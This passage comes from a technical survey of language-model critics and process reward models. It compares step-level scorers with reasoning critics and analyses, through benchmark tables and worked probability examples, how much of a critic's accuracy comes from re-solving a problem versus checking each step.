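The results seem to conflict with the ThinkPRM experiment, in which filtering critiques by the final answer produced a worse critic, and with Xiong and colleagues' view that rewards for individual steps are critical. The base model may again explain part of the difference. When Fan and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its overall verdicts improved quickly, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned to predict that a solution was wrong without checking the steps properly.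 A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output improved at both tasks. Rewarding only the overall verdict may therefore be enough if a model already checks steps when it reasons, but risky otherwise.

The gains were also smaller outside mathematics. On AgentProcessBench, the share of first errors that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 identified rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An AI agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, and then no single step is clearly the cause.

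### What discriminative scorers still offer

Step scoring and reasoning were competing ways to make critics accurate, but they have largely been combined. The most accurate small critics now reason before labeling every step. The table compares balanced F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Critic | Year | Reasons in writing | Training as a critic | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2024 | Yes | None reported | 87.9 |
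| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with TIPS | 2026 | Yes | 3,200 overall verdicts | 85.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 2025 | Yes | None reported | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | No | About 344,000 examples | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B, one critique | 2025 | Yes | 23,000 examples | 77.6 |
| GenPRM-7B, one critique | 2025 | Yes | 23,000 examples | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2025 | No | About 344,000 examples | 73.5 |

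The discriminative scorers perform nearly as well as the GenPRM models of 2025, and the 72-billion-parameter one slightly outperforms GenPRM-32B. The TIPS result is impressive mainly because the critic is so small and its training data so cheap. The critic scores higher than GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, which used a prompt alone and which Fan and colleagues list at 79.4 and 79.3, but lower than o1-mini.

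The main reason to keep using discriminative scorers is that they need less computation. They generate no text, while ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Critics that use tools can need even more computation. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to check a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, running code where needed. Each check took 8,349 tokens on average, against 2,560 for the untrained model. When choosing among 128 solutions, this critic picked a right answer on 79.0% of MATH problems, compared with 70.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On the easier GSM8K problems, the discriminative scorer did better, with 95.4% against 93.3%.

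Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off on competition problems. With a small token budget, generating more solutions and taking the most common answer worked better than using the tokens for GenPRM's critiques. The critiques were the better use of tokens only with a larger budget.

Discriminative scorers also can't loop or run out of tokens before returning a score. ThinkPRM's scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them less useful for ranking several plausible solutions. Once ThinkPRM has rejected one step, it also becomes more likely to reject those that follow, a weakness Khalifa and colleagues call step label interference.

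Researchers continue to develop scorers that don't write out their reasoning. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) describes one that judges each step of a software-testing task with a single token and agreed with human-verified labels on 77% of steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a new way to train threshold-based scorers. In that paper's ProcessBench comparison, however, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had far more step labels, was still the strongest overall.

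Reasoning critics can now supply such labels. The best ScalePRM scorer on ProcessBench learned from a million critiques by Qwen3-32B, though it writes no reasons with its scores. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* similarly transfers a language model's judgement to a dedicated scorer without human labels or known answers. A developer can therefore generate long critiques once, for training, and then check millions of steps with a scorer that needs less compute.

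## Solving the problem again versus checking the steps

A critic that reasons before giving its verdict can use that reasoning to solve the problem itself and compare answers, or to check the steps it was given.

A critic that re-solves the problem works out its own answer from the problem alone. It then finds the answer in the given solution and accepts the solution if the two match, regardless of the steps.

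Step checking doesn't require the critic to have an answer of its own. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines it formally. The critic looks at step sᵢ in the light of the problem and the earlier steps, and searches for m kinds of error. The value eⱼ is 1 if the step contains error j and 0 otherwise:

V(sᵢ) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₘ)

V is 1 for a step without errors and 0 otherwise. The solution is sound only if V is 1 for every step, and the first error is the first step where V is 0.

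### One problem, three solutions

A problem from the case studies of Zhou, Xu and colleagues shows how solving a problem again differs from checking the steps. Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), possibly the same one, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. There are 36 equally likely ordered pairs. The sum is odd only if exactly one of them picks 2, which happens in 10 pairs, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

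GPT-4o wrote a solution with a wrong answer. In condensed form:

- Step 0: Of the six primes, only 2 is even.
- Step 1: For the sum to be even, both numbers must therefore be odd.
- Step 2: Both are odd in 5 × 5 = 25 of the 36 pairs, so the probability is 25/36.

Step 1 is false, because 2 + 2 is also even.

Now suppose that a second solution reaches the right answer through a flawed step:

- Step 0: There are 6 × 6 = 36 ordered pairs.
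- Step 1: Order doesn't affect the sum, so there are 18 equally likely unordered pairs.
- Step 2: The sum is odd in five of them, where 2 is paired with an odd prime.
- Step 3: The probability is 1 − 5/18 = 13/18.

The error is again in step 1. The 21 unordered pairs are not equally likely, because a double such as (3, 3) can occur in only one order.

A third solution is sound but unusual:

- Step 0: Give the number 2 a mark of +1 and each odd prime a mark of −1. The sum is even exactly when the product of the two marks is +1.
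- Step 1: The average mark for one pick is (1 − 5)/6 = −2/3.
- Step 2: The picks are independent, so the average product is (−2/3)² = 4/9.
- Step 3: If p is the probability of an even sum, then p − (1 − p) = 4/9, so p = 13/18.

The table shows the verdicts of three critics. One re-solves the problem correctly, one re-solves it but makes the same mistake as GPT-4o, and one checks every step correctly.

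| Solution | Re-solving, gets 13/18 | Re-solving, gets 25/36 | Correct step checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Rejects, without a location | Accepts | Rejects at step 1 |
| Right answer, flawed step | Accepts | Rejects, for a bad reason | Rejects at step 1 |
| Sound, unusual method | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

The re-solving critic misjudges the second solution and can't locate the error in the first, even when it solves the problem correctly. If it solves the problem wrongly, all three of its verdicts are unreliable. The step checker gets everything right in this table only because it is assumed to make no mistakes. A real checker might reject the third solution because the method is unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues guard against this in their prompt by warning critics that a solution may use more than one approach.

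Step checking can also fail on the first solution. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reviewed GPT-4o's work, it repeated the claim in step 1, approved it and accepted the solution. Yet the same critic had worked out the correct answer, 13/18, while reviewing Llama-3.1-8B's solution to the same problem. That solution contradicted itself by counting odd sums as even, and the critic detected the contradiction. The critic could solve the problem but didn't when the solution it was reviewing looked consistent.

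### False alarms from the critic's own wrong answer

The opposite failure appears in another of the team's case studies. Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each ball a different colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob returns either of the two balls that now share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B gave this answer, but GPT-4o, acting as the critic, rejected it. GPT-4o first counted two of the six balls as working, but then required Bob to return one specific ball and gave the probability as 1/5. One specific ball out of six would give 1/6, so its answer did not follow from its own argument.

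Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured how common such cases are by having GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's critiques of correct solutions. For each critique, GPT-4.1-mini first decided whether GPT-4o had solved any of the problem itself, then used the reference answer to check that work for mistakes. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms came with such a mistake, and the share was lower on easier problems. The team concludes that the critic's own faulty reference solutions are a major cause of false alarms.

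The figure probably overstates how often a critic solved the whole problem and compared answers. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count partial and implicit solutions, including any statement of what is true about the problem. QwQ-32B-Preview's critique of the cosine solution would probably count because it stated the correct identity, even though it never calculated n. The study also gives no comparable rate of mistakes in critiques that correctly accepted a solution, so it is hard to tell how many of the mistakes caused the rejection.

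The figure also covers more than mathematics. There were 367,920 critiques, but the mathematics part of the study could have supplied at most 281,640 (2,347 problems, with eight solutions from each of 15 generators). The rest must have come from the multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and logical reasoning. About 60% of the false alarms on hard problems had no detected solving mistake, so critics evidently reject correct solutions for other reasons too.

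### How far critics rely on re-solving

If a critic did nothing but re-solve, its scores would follow a predictable pattern. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, derive it for a problem with k possible answers. The critic finds the right answer with probability c, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other k − 1 options. It then accepts a right answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). For a critic that only accepts or rejects, their measure of performance is the same as balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance and catch rates:

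balanced accuracy = ½ [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

Suppose a critic solves the problem again, gets it right with probability c, and accepts a solution only if its answer matches. With four options and c = 0.7, the critic accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. At c = 0.25, it does no better than chance. For open-ended problems, where two independent mistakes rarely coincide, balanced accuracy approaches (1 + c)/2. These figures are upper limits, because models with similar training may tend to reach the same wrong answer, which the critic would then accept.

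Under the formula, a critic can also do worse than chance. With three options and c = 0, it accepts no right answers and rejects only the half of the wrong answers that differ from its own, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 50% on hard reasoning questions, some of which had three options, and they offer the same explanation. They saw nothing similar in mathematics, where a critic that never solved the problem would reject nearly everything and score about 50%.

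In other respects, the critics in their mathematics tests did not behave as if they were only solving the problem again. A critic that did so should reject almost every wrong answer to an open-ended problem, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct caught only 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. In the other 83%, it must have either made the same mistake independently or followed the solution it was given. It seems unlikely to have made the same mistake that often, and the primes example shows a critic following a solution.

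Some critics would have done better by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard problems, so this method could have given it a balanced accuracy of up to 80%, but it reached about 70%. It solved about 80% of a medium-difficulty group, which could have given it a balanced accuracy of 90%, but it reached about 75%. These comparisons are rough because they use average solving rates and assume independent mistakes.

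*S2J* (2025) calls this failure the solve-to-judge gap and defines it as P(j = 0 | s = 1), the probability that a model misjudges a problem it can solve. The gap may arise partly because chat models do little solving when they write a critique. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to critique a solution by Qwen3-4B and 482 to write its own, so a typical critique was too short to contain a solution of the usual length.

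### Solving in the critiques of reasoning-trained models

The 39.1% figure comes entirely from GPT-4o, so it can't be assumed to hold for reasoning-trained critics. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning switched on, but they report no analysis of what those critiques contained. Like the chat models, both accepted more of the correct solutions when the problems were easier. They also caught more of the wrong solutions to easier problems, which the chat models had not done consistently. Both trends could occur because a critic re-solves hard problems less reliably or because it has more difficulty following the steps of their solutions.

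Reasoning-trained models sometimes mix the two methods in a single critique. Khalifa and colleagues reproduce ThinkPRM-14B's critique of the solution about a block with a missing corner. The model checked each step but also considered deriving the surface area from the new solid's dimensions. It dropped the idea without doing the calculation, so solving the problem again did not contribute to its verdict.

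Critics also use checks that belong to neither route. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists several, such as checking an answer's units or substituting it back into the problem. In the cosine problem, substituting n = 28 gives about 0.88 on one side and −0.88 on the other, so the critic can tell that the answer is wrong without finding the right answer or reading any of the steps.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) includes an example of a similar check on a program. The program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. Qwen3.5-35B traced it for n = 3 and s = 3 and found that it returned a tree with a total of 5. The model worked out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so the program should have reported that no such tree exists. The critic had to solve a small part of the problem but didn't have to write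 its own program. A larger model had traced the program on five other inputs and found no bugs.

Researchers do not seem to have measured what share of a reasoning critic's text goes into solving the problem. The closest evidence is also from Elasky and colleagues, who recorded whether critics worked anything out for themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule. In one condition the critic saw only the problem and a proposed answer, and in another it also saw a review by a stronger model.

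| Critic (May 2026) | Tasks | Did its own checking, answer only | Did its own checking, with another model's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 78% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Programming | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 61% | 25% |

After seeing the review, three of the critics nearly always did some checking of their own. The other two, including gpt-oss-20b, mostly stopped checking and summarised what the reviewer had written. Since gpt-oss-20b is reasoning-trained, this kind of training evidently does not guarantee independent checking. The percentages for programming come from only about 20 critiques for each type of outcome. They also count any derivation by the critic, so they don't distinguish solving the whole problem from testing a single step.

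In the same study, models were better at judging answers than at producing them. Stronger models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems judged 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. Re-solving the problems could account for much of this difference without any step checking. If a model solves a fraction c of the problems and checks each answer against a second, independent attempt, it judges correctly about c² + (1 − c) of the time, which is 76% for c = 0.6 and 81% for c = 0.74. The estimate would be higher if some problems were much easier than others, and lower if the model repeated its mistakes.

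### A shortcut or a legitimate check

Researchers disagree about whether a critic should solve the problem at all. *RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark in which the critic must find and then correct the errors in a solution, treats solving the problem independently as a shortcut. A second model flags critiques that solve the problem first and criticise the solution afterwards. This makes sense for the benchmark, because a model can ignore the given solution and still produce a correct answer, and that answer doesn't measure the quality of its critique.

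Re-solving is also a poor basis for training a model to reason well. Like comparison with the reference answer, it rewards the second solution to the primes problem, and it can't show the model which step to change. A proof may not have a final answer to compare.

By contrast, *S2J* trains critics to solve the problem before they compare two candidate answers. The critic gets separate rewards for its solution and its verdict, which encourages it to use the solution when judging. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, combines the two approaches. Its critic restates a claim, checks whether the earlier results support it, and then tries to derive it another way or test it on special cases. The critic sees only the claim and the results it depends on, so the rest of the solver's work can't influence it.

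An independent derivation is especially useful when a solution leaves something out. Suppose GPT-4o had written only that two odd numbers have an even sum, that 25 of the 36 pairs consist of two odd numbers, and that the probability is therefore 25/36. Every statement before the conclusion would be true. A step checker would have to detect the missing pair (2, 2) at the last step, whereas a critic that solved the problem correctly could detect the error just by comparing answers. Strong generators often make this kind of mistake, so re-solving may help most with the errors that are hardest for step checkers to detect.

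A mismatch between the critic's answer and the given one is stronger evidence of an error when the critic is better at solving the problem. If half of the given answers to a set of open-ended problems are right and the critic solves 90% of such problems, a mismatch means about a 91% chance that the given answer is wrong. If the critic solves only 20%, the chance is about 56%, barely above the initial 50%, and rejecting every mismatch would throw out 80% of the right answers. Even with the weaker critic, matching answers are strong evidence that the given answer is right, provided that the two models don't tend to make the same mistakes, but they are not evidence about the steps. On hard problems, then, a mismatch is a good reason to look for a faulty step but not enough to reject the solution without finding one.

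This limit partly applies to step checking too, because a critic that can't solve a problem may also struggle to judge the steps of a solution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that called a proof by o3 essentially correct, but found a critical flaw in it when given a reference solution and marking scheme. The flaw was an inequality that fails for some values. A critic could in principle have found this flaw by testing numbers, as QwQ did with the cosine identity, but it would first have had to suspect that step.

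## How much of the gain comes from solving the problem again

Reasoning-trained models are better than chat models at solving problems and also better at criticising solutions. An accounting identity relates the two gains by splitting a critic's catch rate according to whether it can solve the problem:

catch rate = s × c₁ + (1 − s) × c₀

Here s is the share of problems that the critic can solve by itself, c₁ is its catch rate on flawed solutions to those problems, and c₀ is its catch rate on flawed solutions to the others. The formula assumes that every problem has the same number of flawed solutions.

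In an invented example, a chat model solves 40% of a set of problems. It catches 80% of the flawed solutions to problems it can solve and 30% of the flawed solutions to problems it can't, so its overall catch rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. A reasoning-trained model solves 80% of the same problems. If it had the same 80% and 30% catch rates, it would catch 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 70%, overall. If it actually catches 85%, then 20 of the 35 extra points correspond to better solving and the other 15 to better checking.

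### Why the split does not show causes

The 20-point difference is correlated with solving the problem but may not be caused by it. Problems that a model can solve tend to be easier in other ways, with shorter arguments and more familiar methods, so a critic might catch more errors on them without working out an answer.

The split also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the reasoning-trained model reaches 85% with c₁ = 0.9 and c₀ = 0.65. If it kept those rates but solved only 40% of the problems, it would catch 75%, so solving more problems would account for 10 points of the gain and better checking for 25. If it instead reached 85% with c₁ = 1 and c₀ = 0.25, solving more problems would account for 30 points and better checking for 5.

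A critic can rely entirely on re-solving the problem without its catch rate showing this. If it only compares final answers, it rejects almost every wrong answer to an open-ended problem, because its own answer, right or wrong, rarely matches. Both c₁ and c₀ are then close to 1, and the identity attributes nothing to solving. The weakness shows in the acceptance rate for right answers, which falls to about s because the critic rejects those it failed to find.

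No published study appears to report s, c₁ and c₀ for a chat model and a reasoning-trained model built from the same base, so the available evidence is less direct.

### Showing the critic a reference answer

If reasoning critics do better mainly because they solve the problem themselves, giving a chat model the answer should remove most of their lead over it. Wu and colleagues ran their critics with and without a reference on ProcessBench and their own OPV-Bench.

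OPV-Bench contains about 2,200 solutions to problems from school to undergraduate level, roughly half of them flawed. Reasoning-trained models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families solved the problems, and a chat model condensed their working into finished solutions of about seven steps. The benchmark excludes multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which a model can get right by guessing. Three experts judged each solution using a reference. A solution counted as sound only if all three judged it sound, and as flawed only if at least two marked errors no more than two steps apart. Gaps that two or three sentences could fix did not count as errors.

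The F1 scores below combine the acceptance rate with precision, the share of accepted solutions that are sound, and are not balanced F1. A flawed solution counts as accepted if the critic rejects it but names the wrong step. The team trained the critic OPV-32B from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with expert labels.

| Critic (December 2025) | Kind | ProcessBench F1, without → with reference | OPV-Bench F1, without → with reference |
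|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Reasoning-trained | 79.3 → 77.7 | 64.7 → 71.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Reasoning-trained | 80.3 → 78.8 | 64.1 → 66.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning-trained | 73.6 → 60.8 | 71.1 → 76.3 |
| OPV-32B | Reasoning-trained, then trained as a critic | 76.8 → 76.2 | 74.7 → 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Chat | 69.8 → 71.7 | 67.8 → 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step scorer | 73.2 → 74.0 | 66.0 → 66.5 |

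Providing the reference answer slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's score on ProcessBench but raised it by 6.5 points on the harder OPV-Bench. The model may be able to work out what it needs on ProcessBench problems without the reference, but often fail to do so on OPV-Bench. This is only an inference, because a critic that never used an answer would also gain nothing from seeing one on ProcessBench.

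Some of the critics do not fit this reading. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost almost 13 points on ProcessBench when given the reference, mainly because its acceptance rate fell from about 98% to 87%. It may have treated differences from the reference as errors, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. The step scorer's performance hardly changed on either benchmark, and the chat model's improved on both.

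The reference may also have shown critics some of the working, since the prompt describes it as a solution that might have gaps or be just a hint. This would explain why DeepSeek-R1-0528 improved more at locating errors on OPV-Bench than at noticing them, because a final answer alone gives little help in finding the wrong step. The published figures imply that its catch rate rose from about 66% to 77%, and its location rate from about 36% to 54%.

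### Giving the chat model the answer

Comparing DeepSeek-V3-0324 with DeepSeek-R1-0528 comes closest to a direct test because they share a base model. The rates below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Wu and colleagues list for each part of ProcessBench.

| Critic on ProcessBench (December 2025) | Catch rate | Location rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, without reference | 90.8 | 61.0 | 92.9 |
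| DeepSeek-V3-0324, with reference | 95.0 | 64.7 | 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, without reference | 97.8 | 78.3 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, with reference | 98.6 | 78.4 | 89.4 |

Without a reference, the reasoning model caught flawed solutions at a rate 7 percentage points higher than the chat model. Showing the chat model the reference narrowed that gap by 4.2 points, or 60%. In locating errors, the reasoning model led by 17.3 points, and the reference narrowed the gap by only 3.7 points, or about 21%.

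Most of the gain in locating errors therefore seems to come from something other than knowing the answer. Results with the reference probably overestimate how much a critic's own answer helps, because the reference is nearly always right and the critic's answer is sometimes wrong. Deriving an answer could still help more than seeing the reference, because the model also gets intermediate results, which it may use better than a reference it only reads.

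On OPV-Bench, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored 64.7 without a reference, below the chat model's 67.8. Reasoning training therefore does not improve criticism on every set of solutions. Adding a reference raised the chat model's score to 71.7, so on these problems the reference helped more than reasoning training did.

### Noticing an error and placing it

The same results include separate scores for detecting an error and locating it. On ProcessBench without a reference, DeepSeek-R1-0528 had an F1 of 94.1 when any rejection of a flawed solution counted, and 79.3 when it had to identify the step containing the error. A critic that compared only final answers could do well on the first measure, but it would have to guess the step, and it would usually guess wrong because a typical solution has five to nine steps.

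DeepSeek-R1-0528, the reasoning model, named the right step in about 80% of the flawed solutions it caught, compared with about 67% for DeepSeek-V3-0324, the chat model. R1 also caught more flawed solutions. At V3's 67%, those extra catches would have raised the share of all flawed solutions in which the model named the right step by about 4.7 points. At R1's 80%, they would have raised it by 5.6 points. Catching more flawed solutions therefore accounts for between a quarter and a third of the 17.3-point gain, and locating errors more accurately accounts for the rest.

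Comparing final answers could explain only the part of the gain that comes from detecting that a solution is wrong. Re-solving might still help a critic locate the error, because it can compare its own derivation with the given one and look for where they differ. This works best when both use the same approach. A valid solution can differ from the critic's derivation at the first step, so the critic still has to decide whether the difference is an error.

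*Cliff* (2026), a study of training models from the first mistake in a solution, also found that judging solutions depends less on solving ability than one might expect. It compared several models' accuracy at solving problems with how closely they agreed with human experts on the first wrong step. The strongest solver was also the most reliable judge, but Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B still agreed well with the experts despite solving noticeably fewer problems.

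### Right answers reached through flawed steps

Solutions with a right answer but a flawed step offer a cleaner test. If a critic solves the problem correctly and only compares final answers, it will accept all of these solutions. To catch the flawed step, it has to do something more.

Wu and colleagues reproduce a case in which OPV-32B objected to a step in a solution that reached the right answer. The problem asks for the minimum of (a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴)(1/a⁴ + 1/b⁴ + 1/c⁴) for positive numbers with a + b ≤ c. The solution assumes that a = b because the expression is symmetric in a and b, and it finds the correct minimum, 297/8. OPV-32B rejected the assumption because symmetry alone does not prove that the minimum occurs at a = b. The solution later asserts without proof that other values give a larger result. A critic that solved the problem itself and got 297/8 would have had no reason to object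 to the answer.

OPV-32B checked 674,000 mathematics entries from a public training set that had been filtered only by final answer. It checked each entry eight times and rejected 53,700 at least six times. Experts reviewed 50 of these rejections and upheld 44. The errors they confirmed included faulty logic, changes to the problem and false added conditions. These results show that a model can learn to find such errors, but OPV-32B was trained on expert labels, so they provide little evidence about critics that work from a prompt alone.

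Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, includes 259 flawed solutions with right final answers. Zheng and colleagues did not publish critics' scores for these solutions separately, but Wu and colleagues' results set a lower limit on how many one critic caught. Without a reference, DeepSeek-R1-0528 missed only 19 of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Even if all 19 had right answers, it caught 240 of the 259, or 93%.

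| Critic on Omni-MATH, without reference (December 2025) | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions with a right answer that the critic accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 212 of 241 (88%) | At most 19 of 259 (7%) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 213 of 241 (88%) | At most 65 of 259 (25%) |

Both groups of solutions have right answers, so a critic that compared only answers should accept similar shares of each. Part of the difference could arise if the flawed solutions belong to harder problems, which the critic gets wrong more often. But to explain the whole difference, DeepSeek-R1-0528 would have to fail on almost all of those problems while solving most of the others. That seems unlikely for a model that solved 87.1% of the 2025 AIME problems in the same study, so it probably found fault with the steps.

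The chat model evidently checked steps too, since it accepted at most a quarter of the flawed solutions. Step checking therefore did not begin with reasoning training. We can't tell from these limits how much better the reasoning model was on this group, because all 65 solutions the chat model missed might have had wrong answers.

*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark covering mathematics and engineering, collects similar cases in a subset called "Lucky Guess". Its critics receive the reference answer, so the subset directly tests whether they examine the derivation. In one example, flawed working gives the correct value, 4π, so a checker that looks only at the answer accepts it.

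Solving ability can matter even when comparing answers doesn't help because the final answer is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied solutions to difficult science problems that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as a numerical search on a problem meant to test analysis. Judges tended to miss these shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves. The shortcuts are not step errors, since the search may be carried out correctly, but the finding suggests that knowing how to solve a problem also affects how well a critic evaluates someone else's method.

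### Telling the critic to solve first

Another way to study re-solving is to change the critic's instructions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues told the critic to solve the problem first and refer to its own work when judging the solution. They compared this prompt with their usual one, which calls for an explanation and a verdict, and with a short one that calls for a step-by-step check. The critic was the chat model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and it judged mathematics solutions from all 15 generators.

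The main patterns held with every prompt tested. The critic accepted more of the right answers when problems were easier, and it caught fewer of the wrong answers when they came from stronger generators. The study varied the prompts to check whether its findings held, so it does not report how much solving the problem first raised or lowered accuracy.

The drop in the catch rate is surprising if the critic has solved the problem, even if it sometimes makes the same mistakes as the generator. The critic could be copying the solution, because the prompt shows it before the critic starts solving. Or the critic may ignore its own answer when the given solution looks convincing. An instruction to solve first doesn't guarantee an independent check. Hiding the solution until the critic has committed to an answer would be a better test.

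Zhang, Fu and colleagues used the opposite instruction in one of the baselines for their tool-using critic. The prompt tells the model to inspect the solution step by step and not to solve the problem again, except for a trivial local derivation. It recommends checks such as substituting proposed roots and looking at edge cases. No published experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of instruction on the same reasoning-trained critic. Such an experiment would also need to confirm that the critic followed the instructions, since reasoning-trained models sometimes start solving a problem when asked only to check a solution.

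### Better solvers are often better judges

Several studies have found that models which solve more problems also judge more solutions correctly. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested models on choosing the better of two answers and on solving the same problems. Each model's accuracy was similar on the two tasks, except in coding, where models were more accurate at solving than at judging. On pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o chose correctly 56.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

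This similarity does not mean the judges were solving the problems. A judge that tried to solve each problem could score higher than its solving rate by choosing the answer that matched its own and guessing when neither did. With a solving rate of 57%, it could reach about 78%. Judges that scored no higher than their solving rate were not making full use of their ability.

*S2J* likewise found that models with similar solving ability had similar judging ability, and took this as evidence that solving ability limits judging ability. It also reported the solve-to-judge gap, in which models sometimes misjudged solutions to problems they could solve.

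Zhou, Xu and colleagues examined how the relationship changes with difficulty. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of their 15 models, then compared each model's solving rate with its balanced accuracy as a critic. Over all the problems, the relationship was strong and close to a straight line. Within narrower bands of difficulty, it took different forms:

- On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time on average, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% after some initial improvement.
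- On medium problems, with average success of 40% to 50%, balanced accuracy rose steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On easy problems, with average success of 80% to 90%, judging improved slowly until a model solved about 90% of them. Above that point, small gains in solving went with large gains in judging.

Results for individual models give a rough test of how much of the gain could come from solving the problem again. If a critic judges solutions to open-ended problems only by comparing their answers with its own, its balanced accuracy should rise by about 5 points for each 10-point rise in its solving rate.

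| Difficulty (average success rate) | Solving rates compared | Gain predicted by re-solving alone | Difference observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | About 40% and 60% | 10 points | Almost none |
| 40–50% | About 50% and 80% | 15 points | About 5 points |
| 90–100% | Both nearly 100% | None | About 10 points |

The three rows compare Qwen3-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, another model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in that order. Re-solving alone doesn't predict any of the three differences well. On the easiest problems, both models can find almost every answer, so something else must separate them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues suggest that one factor is the ability to notice subtle mistakes by strong generators. The table gives approximate values for a few models, none of them with extended reasoning, so it can't show how much of the gain in reasoning-trained critics comes from re-solving.

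A correlation also cannot show whether solving causes better judging, because a model that knows more algebra will both find more answers and recognise more false identities. The experiment by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues is more informative because it changed solving ability directly. It made Qwen3-4B a better solver but a slightly worse critic.

Chen and colleagues argue for a closer connection between solving and judging. They start from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference has no source of truth except its own ability to solve the problem. They apply this hypothesis only to tasks with a single answer, which the judge compares with the answer it would reach itself. The hypothesis is much less plausible for worked solutions, because a critic that doesn't know the answer can still notice a contradiction between two steps or find that an identity is false by substituting a number.

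### Proofs without a final answer

A critic checking a proof usually can't compare final answers, because the problem already states what must be proved. Reasoning-trained critics still have a large advantage on these problems. On Hard2Verify, where 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, GPT-5 caught 148 of the 158 flawed solutions in October 2025, while the chat model GPT-4.1 caught 32.

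At most 43 of the benchmark's 200 solutions are to problems with a final answer to compare. GPT-5 caught 116 more flawed solutions than the other model, so even if all 43 were among them, at least 73 were to open-ended problems. Comparing final answers can therefore explain at most 37% of GPT-5's lead. The two models differ in more than reasoning training, so this limit applies to GPT-5's advantage over the other model, not to the effect of the training.

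The ability to solve a problem may still help a critic check proofs, because a critic that can construct its own proof can identify which cases need attention and which lemma is hardest. If Pandit and colleagues are right that a critic needs a minimum level of solving ability, that ability would matter even when the critic doesn't write a full solution during its review.

Step checking alone can be good enough for practical use. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly reviews and revises its own proofs. Its critic reads each proof step by step and separates critical errors, such as false statements, from gaps in justification. The developers observed that it seldom missed critical errors, and that a few more runs would probably catch any it did miss. They also found that some errors it called critical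 were less serious, though those passages nearly always needed revision. These impressions from using the system are weaker evidence than tests on proofs with expert labels.

### The range that the evidence allows

No published study appears to isolate how much of the gain from reasoning training comes from solving the problem again. The best available estimates come from the DeepSeek pair and cover only the benefit of having an answer to compare. On ProcessBench, this benefit could account for roughly a fifth to a third of the gain in locating the first error, and up to about 60% of the much smaller gain in noticing that a solution is flawed. For proofs, it should account for little or none of the gain.

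The range is much wider if "solving" includes the knowledge and techniques a model uses to solve problems. Most of the gain might depend on these, since a critic can use the same algebra to derive an answer or test a step. The Qwen3-4B experiment makes it unlikely that solving skill is enough, but none of the evidence rules out that it is necessary.

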